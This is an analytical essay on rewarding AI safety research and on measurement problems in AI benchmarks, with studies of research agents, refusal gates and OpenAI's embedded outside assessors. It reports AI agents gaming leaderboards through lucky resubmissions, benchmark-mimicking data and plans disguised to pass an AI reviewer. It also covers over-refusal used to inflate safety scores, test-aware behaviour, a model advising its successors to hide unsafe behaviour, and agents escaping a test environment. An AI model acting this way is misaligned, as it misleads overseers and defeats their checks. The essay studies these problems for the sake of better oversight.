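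Using several benchmarks was very important because gains on a single benchmark mostly did not carry over to others. One team working on prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) was scored on one benchmark, and its best method closed 71 percent of the gap there. The same method closed only 2 percent of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12 percent on a third. Three more teams each worked against a single jailbreak benchmark and made progress on it, but their best methods changed the average result on unseen benchmarks by no more than 3 points.

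Even with several benchmarks, a higher reward didn't always mean better behaviour. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, a difference well within the noise. A method near the bottom earned a barely positive reward but scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model. The pattern was similar for prompt injection, where the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. These checks cover only four methods for each of two faults, but the results resemble the proxy curves from the training experiments.

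### What the gates caught

A method also had to pass a check on general capability. The evaluator tested every trained model on college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's interval.

Because the tests used only 200 or 300 items each, a method could pass the gate with a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was large enough to fail the gate, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten, even though some of the runs shared a starting model. The agents' search used much of the loss that the gate allowed, as theory predicts when scoring above a measure's minimum earns no reward.

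A stricter check for a fall in score would need no extra testing. On a 200-item test with scores near 50%, the two models' 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping only after a fall of about 14 points, but a direct test of the difference would detect a fall of about 10. Comparing the models' answers item by item would usually detect even smaller falls.

The most useful gate measured refusals of harmless requests. In the jailbreak experiments, methods that failed this gate closed 80 percent of the gap on HarmBench, a test of harmful compliance, while methods that passed it closed 29 percent. One rejected model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests. Refusing nearly everything is the easiest way to score well on a test of harmful answers, so without the gate the designer would have selected a useless model.

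Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise on two larger models, with 12 agents working on each for a week. This time Petri scored ten safety qualities together. The team also added gates against incoherent output, signs that the model had recognised a test, a significant loss on any one quality, and excessive refusal.

| Result | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
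| Versions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Versions rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for refusing too much | 69 | 84 |
| Best score that passed every gate | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best score among rejected versions | 48.0 | 54.4 |

The gate against losses on a single quality rejected only two versions of the smaller model and none of the larger. The main conflict was therefore between overall safety and helpfulness, and a designer who guarded only against trade-offs between kinds of safety would have missed it.

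Both winners barely passed the refusal gate. On a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals, the smaller model's winner scored 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, but passed because its confidence interval reached down to the limit. When a designer picks the highest score among hundreds of versions that pass, the winner will tend to be close to the limit and may have passed only because of noise. Retesting the winner on new conversations would be a fairer test.

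These runs also used a different formula, because an ordinary geometric mean would have been zero whenever one of the ten qualities failed to improve. The reward was the fraction of qualities that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of their improvements. If a method closes 40 percent of the gap on nine qualities and 1 percent on the tenth, its score is 27.7. If the tenth quality gets slightly worse instead, the formula leaves it out of the mean, and the score rises to 0.9 × 40 = 36. The formula can therefore reward a small loss more than a small gain, and the gate against losses catches only statistically significant ones. The smaller model's winner didn't benefit from this flaw, because it improved every quality by at least 9 percent. But help with harmful tasks, the quality that most often suffered, got worse in 135 of the 340 versions, nearly always by too little to fail the gate.

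In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best resulting model scored 65 percent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the model that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the comparison is weak evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover.

### Re-running, copying and misleading the reviewer

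After the main runs, an AI monitor read the full record of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. It confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer that had to approve its code. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky re-run.

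Resubmitting the same method tends to raise its leaderboard score because the leaderboard keeps the best result. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs will average 3.5 points above the method's true score. Submitting five trivially different methods has nearly the same effect and breaks no rule. The designer can correct for both by rescoring the top entries on fresh runs and ignoring their first results.

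The figure of 2.4 percent counts only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. As safeguards, the team hid the test items from the agents, used the operating system to block access to the held-out data, and required every agent to write up its method before seeing the result. In PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark that gives agents a fixed time to train small language models, some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that somebody else had already tuned.

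The meaning of a score can depend on how the designer counts cheating. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by cheating. It scores 60 percent if cheating counts as success, 40 percent if it counts as failure, and 50 percent if the designer leaves those attempts out. The designer should fix the rule before the test and report the rate of cheating separately.

### The same model, judged by experts

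Benchmarks can score research only when someone has defined success in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research without such a definition, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time to produce a paper on each. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if they had been submitted to a leading conference.

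The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an endless loop of errors, so the agents did better than most of them had predicted. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing obscure.

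The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The agents submitted drafts to AI reviewers, but over about fifteen rounds their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same basic design. The AI reviews included many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but mixed them with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. When outside AI reviewers disagreed, both agents put too much weight on the most lenient. A researcher who can choose between several measures of the same quality will be tempted to rely on the most flattering one, so the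 designer should decide in advance how to combine them.

It is unclear whether such reviews could serve as a reward. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewing agent may have recognised bad work or may reject everything. If it rejects everything, a training process could not learn from its reviews.

The logs contained no significant gaming. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims and report negative results honestly. This differs from the cheating in Anthropic's study, perhaps because these agents had no leaderboard to climb, although the tasks and the number of attempts also differed.

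The experiment covers two papers. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software failed in much the same way. Together with Anthropic's results, this suggests that the same model can be a strong researcher where scores are frequent and easy to get, and a weak one where it has to judge for itself whether an idea is good. Rewarding agents by benchmark will therefore tend to draw automated research towards questions that already have benchmarks.

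Mistakes are also more likely to go unnoticed in research without a good benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. Even without sabotage, agents could then produce a convincing case that a new system is safe, and people could wrongly trust it because neither they nor other agents detect its systematic errors.

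### Do AI systems respond to stated incentives?

Contract theory assumes that a researcher understands the terms of a reward, cares about it and divides their effort to get as much of it as possible. Any of these assumptions may be false for an AI system.

The unspent budgets suggest poor division of effort. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, describe a more direct test by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, in which an AI agent divided a budget between the stages of a project. In one version, the agent chose the split itself. In the other, it only estimated how much quality each amount of spending would produce, and a standard algorithm chose the split. The second version preserved more of the project's quality, especially when money was short or the project was hard. The agent could predict costs and benefits reasonably well but was worse at acting on its own predictions.

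Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested whether language models respond to a promised reward. Two models were given 60 office tasks, such as finding a meeting time, under four conditions. Half of the runs used a neutral prompt, and the others added that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The smaller model's success rate was 90 percent with the neutral prompt and 87 percent with the incentive prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.62).

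This is weak evidence that such promises have no effect, because the model failed only 6 of the 60 tasks under the neutral prompt. In a paired comparison, the promise would have had to turn all six into successes and cause no new failures to reach statistical significance (p = 2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.03). The bonus was also fictitious. The experiment had no second task that the model could shift effort away from, so it didn't test effort substitution.

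The other two conditions raised success to 100 percent by sending the more valuable tasks to a larger model and allowing a second attempt after a failure. This shows that more resources help, but not that an agent works harder to earn them.

The rest of Su's case is a proposal, tested in simulation, for a system that would let an agent earn a larger computing budget and wider permissions through verified good work. In the simulation, the system raised the value per unit of cost from 7.1 to 16.7. But the simulated agent responds to bonuses because its author programmed it to. Even so, raising the bonus rate by half had no clear effect on the result, while removing the choice of model for each task cut it by 79 percent.

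A 2023 experiment by Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson suggests that a model's training can outweigh the incentives it is given. They put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into a simple shopping task in which the agent's aims conflicted with the customer's. Both models sometimes overrode the customer's wishes. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more to what the customer could observe, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to the tendencies it had acquired in training. Both models are far less capable than current ones, so the difference may not run in the same direction among newer models.

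Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economic tools are still the right ones when an AI supervisor delegates work to other agents. The supervisor can't see everything those agents have read or computed, and experiments have found models pursuing aims that nobody gave them. This shows that hidden information and conflicting aims can occur, but not that a promised payment would resolve the conflict. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen write that an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear than a person's and depends on how its developer trained it.

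Contract theory applies more directly to the company that supplies the agent than to the agent itself. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) is about a provider that could gain by secretly running a cheaper model than the customer expects. The customer pays by results and can buy a second look, as described earlier. A laboratory can use such a contract when it buys research from an outside provider. It has better-tested ways to influence its own agents: training, instructions, permissions and the choice of which results to keep.

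### Training, copies and bulk audits

A bonus gives a person a reason to act differently while it lasts, and most models in contract theory hold the person's preferences fixed. Training changes the system itself, so a habit produced by a reward can remain after the designer withdraws the reward. In Anthropic's main study, only the small target models were trained. The research agents just read their scores and kept notes. If a laboratory used the same leaderboard to train the next generation of research agents, those agents could develop a lasting tendency to resubmit methods that had scored well by luck, and this tendency could appear in unrelated work.

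Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In Anthropic's study, 98 percent of the methods for flattery used the same basic approach, and so did 95 percent of those for power seeking. The researchers started five agents from five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the results were no better. A laboratory with 1,000 copies therefore has much less protection against a shared blind spot than one with 1,000 people. The forum can spread errors as well as discoveries, since each agent can extend the leading agent's code.

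Adding checks helps less when they miss the same false claims. If three independent checks each catch 60 percent of false claims, only 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, escape all three. If the checks are copies that miss the same cases, 40 percent escape. Su derives the 6.4 percent figure as a limit on gaming and notes that it depends on independence, but treats it as a limit on the share of accepted claims that are false. That share also depends on how many of the submitted claims were true. If none were, every accepted claim is false, however few get through. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, so some of its blind spots may have affected all three roles.

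A laboratory has the great advantage of being able to inspect everything. The managers in the Chinese factories checked at most 5 percent of items, whereas Anthropic's monitor read the record of every method. The designer can also restart an agent from the same point with different weights on the measures, which would test effort substitution far more cleanly than any field study of employees, though none of the studies here did this. Auditing every record removes the need to deter researchers with rare inspections and large penalties, but it can find only what the auditor can recognise. A laboratory can measure that ability by planting known violations in the records and counting how many the monitor finds.

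## What is observed in AI benchmarks and laboratories

Anthropic could check every record in its study because it ran the agents, the tests and the leaderboard. People outside an AI company see only the results it chooses to publish. They learn about its internal rewards mostly from company statements, former employees, news reports and lawsuits. This evidence concerns real products and careers, but nobody assigned the rewards at random.

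### Choosing which capability score to publish

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and publish only one version's rating. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so picking the best also improves the product, but it still inflates the rating relative to a rival that submits only one model. The site's operators disputed several of the findings and said that any company could test models there before release.

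Meta also publicised the rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. The publicised rating may have been accurate, but only for the experimental version.

Another weakness of benchmarks with fixed answers is that the test items can end up in the training data. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

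These two faults make each other worse. When a test accepts only one particular solution, a model that remembers the original programmers' fix will pass, but a model that solves the problem differently may fail. A laboratory that pays its coding team for the last few points on such a benchmark may be rewarding memorization. The audit probably missed tests that accept wrong answers, because it looked at problems that models often fail, and models are more likely to pass when a test is too lenient.

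### Testing reliability and safety under favourable conditions

A team can raise a reliability score by testing only where the system performs consistently. In 2023 Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that changing a prompt's format, such as its spacing and punctuation, could move one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. That model is old and small, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, if the airline assistant succeeds on 95 percent of the typed English requests in its test but only 70 percent of all other requests, and those make up 40 percent of real traffic, its true success rate is 85 percent. The team could report 95 percent without saying anything false, as long as nobody asked about the test conditions.

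The timing of tests matters too. Outside evaluators used to receive the final version of a model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo says that final testing could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking earlier access for itself, but a test at the end of development can't prevent harm that happens earlier.

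The crudest way to raise a safety score is to refuse too many requests. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues tested models for this with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of them. Three years later, Chen and colleagues' refusal gate caught research agents exploiting over-refusal to score well, so a benchmark of harmful requests still needs a matching set of harmless ones.

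A model that recognises tests can get a good safety score without refusing anything. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10 percent of ordinary cases but never when it knows it is being tested. If it recognises 70 percent of the tests, its measured violation rate is 3 percent. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which awareness of being tested changed how models behaved. In other joint work, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured what a grader would like over what the user had asked for.

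According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If more capable models are better at spotting tests, their safety scores will rise for that reason alone.

### Which safety tests follow capability

Ren and colleagues looked for safety scores that rise whenever capability does, which is the general form of this problem. The weights in the capability score described earlier are the first principal component of the rescaled benchmark results. This is the set of weights, with squares adding up to 1, that makes the weighted sums vary most across models.

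Among the chat models, this single score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the capability results. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues calculated each correlation from the models' rankings on the two scores. They reversed the scores on some tests so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
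|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions, also used in research on supervision | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safety training | −0.31 |
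| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests largely rose with model capability. The results were similar for training compute, which had a correlation of 0.83 with TruthfulQA scores. On several other tests, more capable models were less safe. Ren and colleagues suggest that MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do, whereas ETHICS measures what it knows, which grows with capability. They warn against relying on this distinction without checking it against measurements.

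Tests with nearly the same name can correlate with capability in opposite directions. BBQ, a test of social bias, has an ambiguous part, where the text doesn't contain the answer, and a part where it does. Scores on the ambiguous part have a correlation of −0.37 with capability, and scores on the other part have a correlation of 0.77. BBQ includes the second part only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported it as a safety result.

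Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, shows exactly how capability can enter a safety score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the true chance of being right at each level of confidence. Suppose one assistant is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence, while another is right 90 percent of the time and states 90 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so the second team would earn a bonus for calibration by improving accuracy. Across chat models the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while calibration error alone had one of 0.201. A designer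 who wants to reward calibration should therefore pay on the first part only.

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low. If their 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.40 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.7, but they are not independent because many belong to the same families. The table is convincing only at its extremes, and the order of the entries in the middle is uncertain.

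Later work shows that the link between safety and capability can change. Chen and colleagues' agents made small models safer but worse at following instructions, so capability growth can't explain the improvement. Rabanser and colleagues found a drop in rule violations that could come from greater capability, better safety training or both. Neither study repeated the correlations on current models, so a laboratory would have to measure them again before using any of these tests to set bonuses.

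### Why equal weights may not be equal

Suppose a laboratory's safety score S has a correlation of 0.8 with its capability score C, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. Then

S = 0.8C + 0.6U

where U is the part of safety unrelated to capability, also with variance 1. (The squares 0.64 and 0.36 add up to 1.) With weights of 0.5 on each score, the reward is

0.5C + 0.5(0.8C + 0.6U) = 0.9C + 0.3U

One unit of capability therefore earns three times as much as one unit of independent safety, even though the designer believes the two aims count equally. Differences in capability account for 90 percent of the total variance (0.81 of 0.90).

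Raising the weight on the safety score narrows the gap between the rewards for capability and independent safety, but no set of positive weights rewards independent safety more. With weights of 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on capability, the reward is 0.82C + 0.54U, where C is capability and U is independent safety. Even with all the weight on the safety score, the reward is 0.8C + 0.6U.

A safety test on which more capable models score worse has the opposite effect. With the sycophancy correlation of −0.67, equal weights give about 0.17C + 0.37U, so safety that is independent of capability (U) is rewarded more than twice as much as capability (C). Adding one such test to the safety score may improve the balance more than a large change in the weights would. One team's work may still change the scores in different proportions.

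### Paying for safety relative to capability

The remedy that follows from Ren and colleagues is to reward differential progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what greater capability would bring anyway. They recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability and that designers look for tests where it is low. A laboratory that has to use a correlated test could subtract the expected part:

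relative safety = (S − 0.8C)/0.6 = U

A designer who intends to weight capability (C) and relative safety (U) equally rewards 0.5C + 0.5U, which is 0.83S − 0.17C in terms of the original safety and capability scores. The weight on measured capability is now negative, so a team can earn more by deliberately doing badly on the capability test, as Holmström and Milgrom warned. The danger is greatest for a safety team that earns a bonus on relative safety alone, because each unit taken off its capability score adds 1.33 units to its relative safety. Someone outside the team should run the capability test, ideally a group that gains from a high score.

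Removing capability from S also increases the share of the variance that is noise. If noise makes up a tenth of the variance in S, and 36 percent of the variance remains after removing capability, then noise makes up 0.1/0.36, or 28 percent, of the remainder. Errors in the capability score add more noise.

A laboratory can avoid the subtraction by giving every safety team the same starting model and paying for improvements to it. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last. Early research on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but later papers returned to measures that did not. Ren and colleagues would prefer to build the control into the test, as calibration error does. A single employer can enforce a rule on its own staff more easily than a research field can, so their doubt applies less to a bonus scheme than to published papers.

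The main objection is that some capability gains make systems safer. An airline assistant that understands the refund rules better will issue fewer wrong refunds, and the passenger doesn't care whether a safety team or a larger model prevented the error. Subtracting capability would deny the safety team any credit for this improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems cause fewer accidents, but reply that safety researchers should leave such problems alone because the company will solve them anyway by making better models. This is a good argument about where to spend extra safety money, but it is weaker when a team could fix a dangerous flaw now, a year before the next model does.

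A model can also become more dangerous without its relative safety score getting worse. More capable models usually score higher on the WMDP test, which measures knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A new model that scores exactly as its capability predicts has average relative safety, even though it is more dangerous than the previous model. The decision to release a system should therefore depend on its absolute level of safety, for example through a gate. Relative safety is better suited to judging what a safety team contributed.

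Researchers outside companies face the same temptation to relabel their work. Ren and colleagues describe three ways this happens: people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies publish correlated scores to look responsible, and applicants describe capability work as safety to win grants. They base this on experience in the field and don't measure how often it happens.

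### What companies reward

OpenAI's large equity awards don't show what a manager praises or promotes, and companies publish little about that.

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control much more capable AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. The claim that OpenAI broke its promise rests on Leike and those sources.

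In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, those documents could reveal how managers set bonuses and promotions.

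Microsoft has gone further than most technology companies in tying pay to security, the part of safety concerned with protection against intruders. In 2023 hackers broke into American officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems, and federal reviewers later called the company's security culture inadequate. In May 2024 Microsoft said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. The next month its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of each leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity alone. In August the company made security a formal part of every employee's performance review, which managers use when recommending promotions, raises and bonuses.

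No leading AI laboratory appears to have published a comparable rule for the safety of its models. Microsoft's rule also affects a fairly small part of its leaders' pay. For the year ending in June 2024, the board cut the cash bonus of Satya Nadella, the chief executive, by about $5.5 million at his request because of the security failures. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, nearly all of it in shares. The cut was about 7 percent of that total, and an ordinary movement in the share price could change the value of his shares by more than that within weeks.

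It is impossible to tell from Microsoft's later record whether the change made the company more secure. Microsoft assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security work at about the same time. It also made the change after an unusually bad year, and such a year tends to be followed by a better one anyway. Better security work can even make the record look worse, since people who search harder find more breaches. To find out whether the bonus works, a company could introduce it in randomly chosen divisions first and have the same outside team test every division. Even then, the bonus might work partly by attracting more careful recruits, so the company would have to follow existing staff separately to see whether it changed their effort.

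### Cash or equity for people who judge risk

Equity creates a conflict of interest for employees who judge whether a model is safe. Suppose an evaluator owns $1.5 million in shares, and a warning would delay a release and lower the company's value by 10 percent, costing the evaluator $150,000. The shares also give the evaluator some incentive to prevent accidents, because a disaster would reduce their value too. But if the feared accident would halve the company's value, the warning makes financial sense for the evaluator only when the accident is at least 20 percent likely. A sensible safety rule would stop a release at a far lower risk, especially if most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

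Critics of this arrangement want companies to pay risk evaluators entirely in cash. Contract theory supports flat pay here because nobody can measure the quality of a warning when it is given, and equity rewards the opposite of what the job requires.

One reply is that a warning carries more weight when the person giving it stands to lose money by it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Many people took his concerns more seriously as a result. OpenAI withdrew the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Evaluators who own shares like everyone else may also find it easier to win their colleagues' trust, so colleagues might resist a costly decision less.

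Whether to pay evaluators in cash or equity depends on where warnings fail. If evaluators notice dangers but keep quiet, cash will produce more warnings. If they speak up and managers ignore them, equity could make each warning more persuasive, because evaluators who own it sacrifice something by warning. A company could rely less on persuasion by deciding in advance what it will do at each level of risk. The evaluator's loyalty or sacrifice would then matter much less, but such rules are hard to write for dangers that nobody has seen before. The case for cash seems stronger overall, because evaluators have to give a warning before it can persuade anyone.

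Cost is a lesser obstacle, since a company of OpenAI's size could afford the $75 million a year needed to pay fifty evaluators $1.5 million each in cash instead of shares. The company would first have to decide who counts as an evaluator, and senior executives, who often make the final decision, would be the hardest to include.

Some people have suggested paying evaluators nothing until events prove them right and then giving them a large prize. This would exclude anyone without other income, and if a warning prevents an accident, there is no accident to prove the evaluator right. Others propose shares that pay only if AI turns out to be both safe and very beneficial, but someone would have to judge fairly, many years later, whether that had happened.

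Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares also doesn't protect them from losing their salary if they are fired. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn of 2026, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outside researchers. The newsletter argues that the dismissals, whether or not they were justified, may make others more reluctant to talk to outsiders.

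### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

A company can also bring in people who own none of its shares and have no career there. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company set out seven principles for such work later that month, including one that gives it time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

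| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice (six people, four months) | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff only |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader test of OpenAI's monitors is still under negotiation |
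| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks) | A handful of models; no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of this access goes well beyond what outside testers usually get. Apollo can see training code and data, intermediate versions of models, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and the available reasoning. This lets it check whether training rewarded models for undermining their controls, which nobody could learn from the finished model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, can set its own priorities within the chosen run.

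The terms also let OpenAI influence what the assessors find. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. According to thezvi's account of the published terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns in these interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and may ask for redactions, but it has agreed not to hide something merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI withheld something for a permitted reason or because it was unfavourable.

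Who chooses the sample matters more than its size. Suppose one of ten training runs contains a serious fault that any careful assessor who examined that run would find. If assessors examine three runs at random, they have a 30 percent chance of finding the fault. If a company knows where it is and picks three other runs, they cannot find it. METR's assignment is less exposed to this problem because the largest run is an obvious place to look and is hard to present as unimportant.

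Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of how an assessor tries to stay independent. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. It will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report without redactions. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a larger assessment in 2027, though they have not settled the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI, even though it is unpaid.

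Goodfire's position is more awkward. OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined, according to a report by The Information cited in the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter describes the arrangement as closer to contract work for OpenAI than to independent assessment. Such work can still make models safer, but it provides less of a check on OpenAI's claims.

Critics say that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed employees, said that OpenAI had overpromised employee-like access and wanted to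 retreat from the promise quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The two sides largely agree on the facts. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes from the same terms that the assessments can't be truly independent. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The two sides disagree about whether the pilots are a first step or a retreat, and the scope of the 2027 agreements will be better evidence than either side's statements so far.

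An assessor with full access but too few people would still struggle to analyze all the material reliably. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

If Apollo finds that a model tried to undermine its controls, that finding will stand however few models it examined. Because the scope is narrow, however, finding nothing could mean that the models are safe, that Apollo missed the relevant period or that a record was withheld. Researchers at Nightingale expect that the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching any definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

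An audit changes what researchers do only if its findings have consequences for them. Transluce's terms specify who receives its report and how to appeal a refusal, but they don't commit OpenAI to delay a release or reduce anyone's bonus after a bad result. In 2027, Transluce plans to examine how OpenAI uses safety tests to decide whether a model is ready for the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). That study could show whether the tests affect those decisions, but not how they affect pay and promotion.
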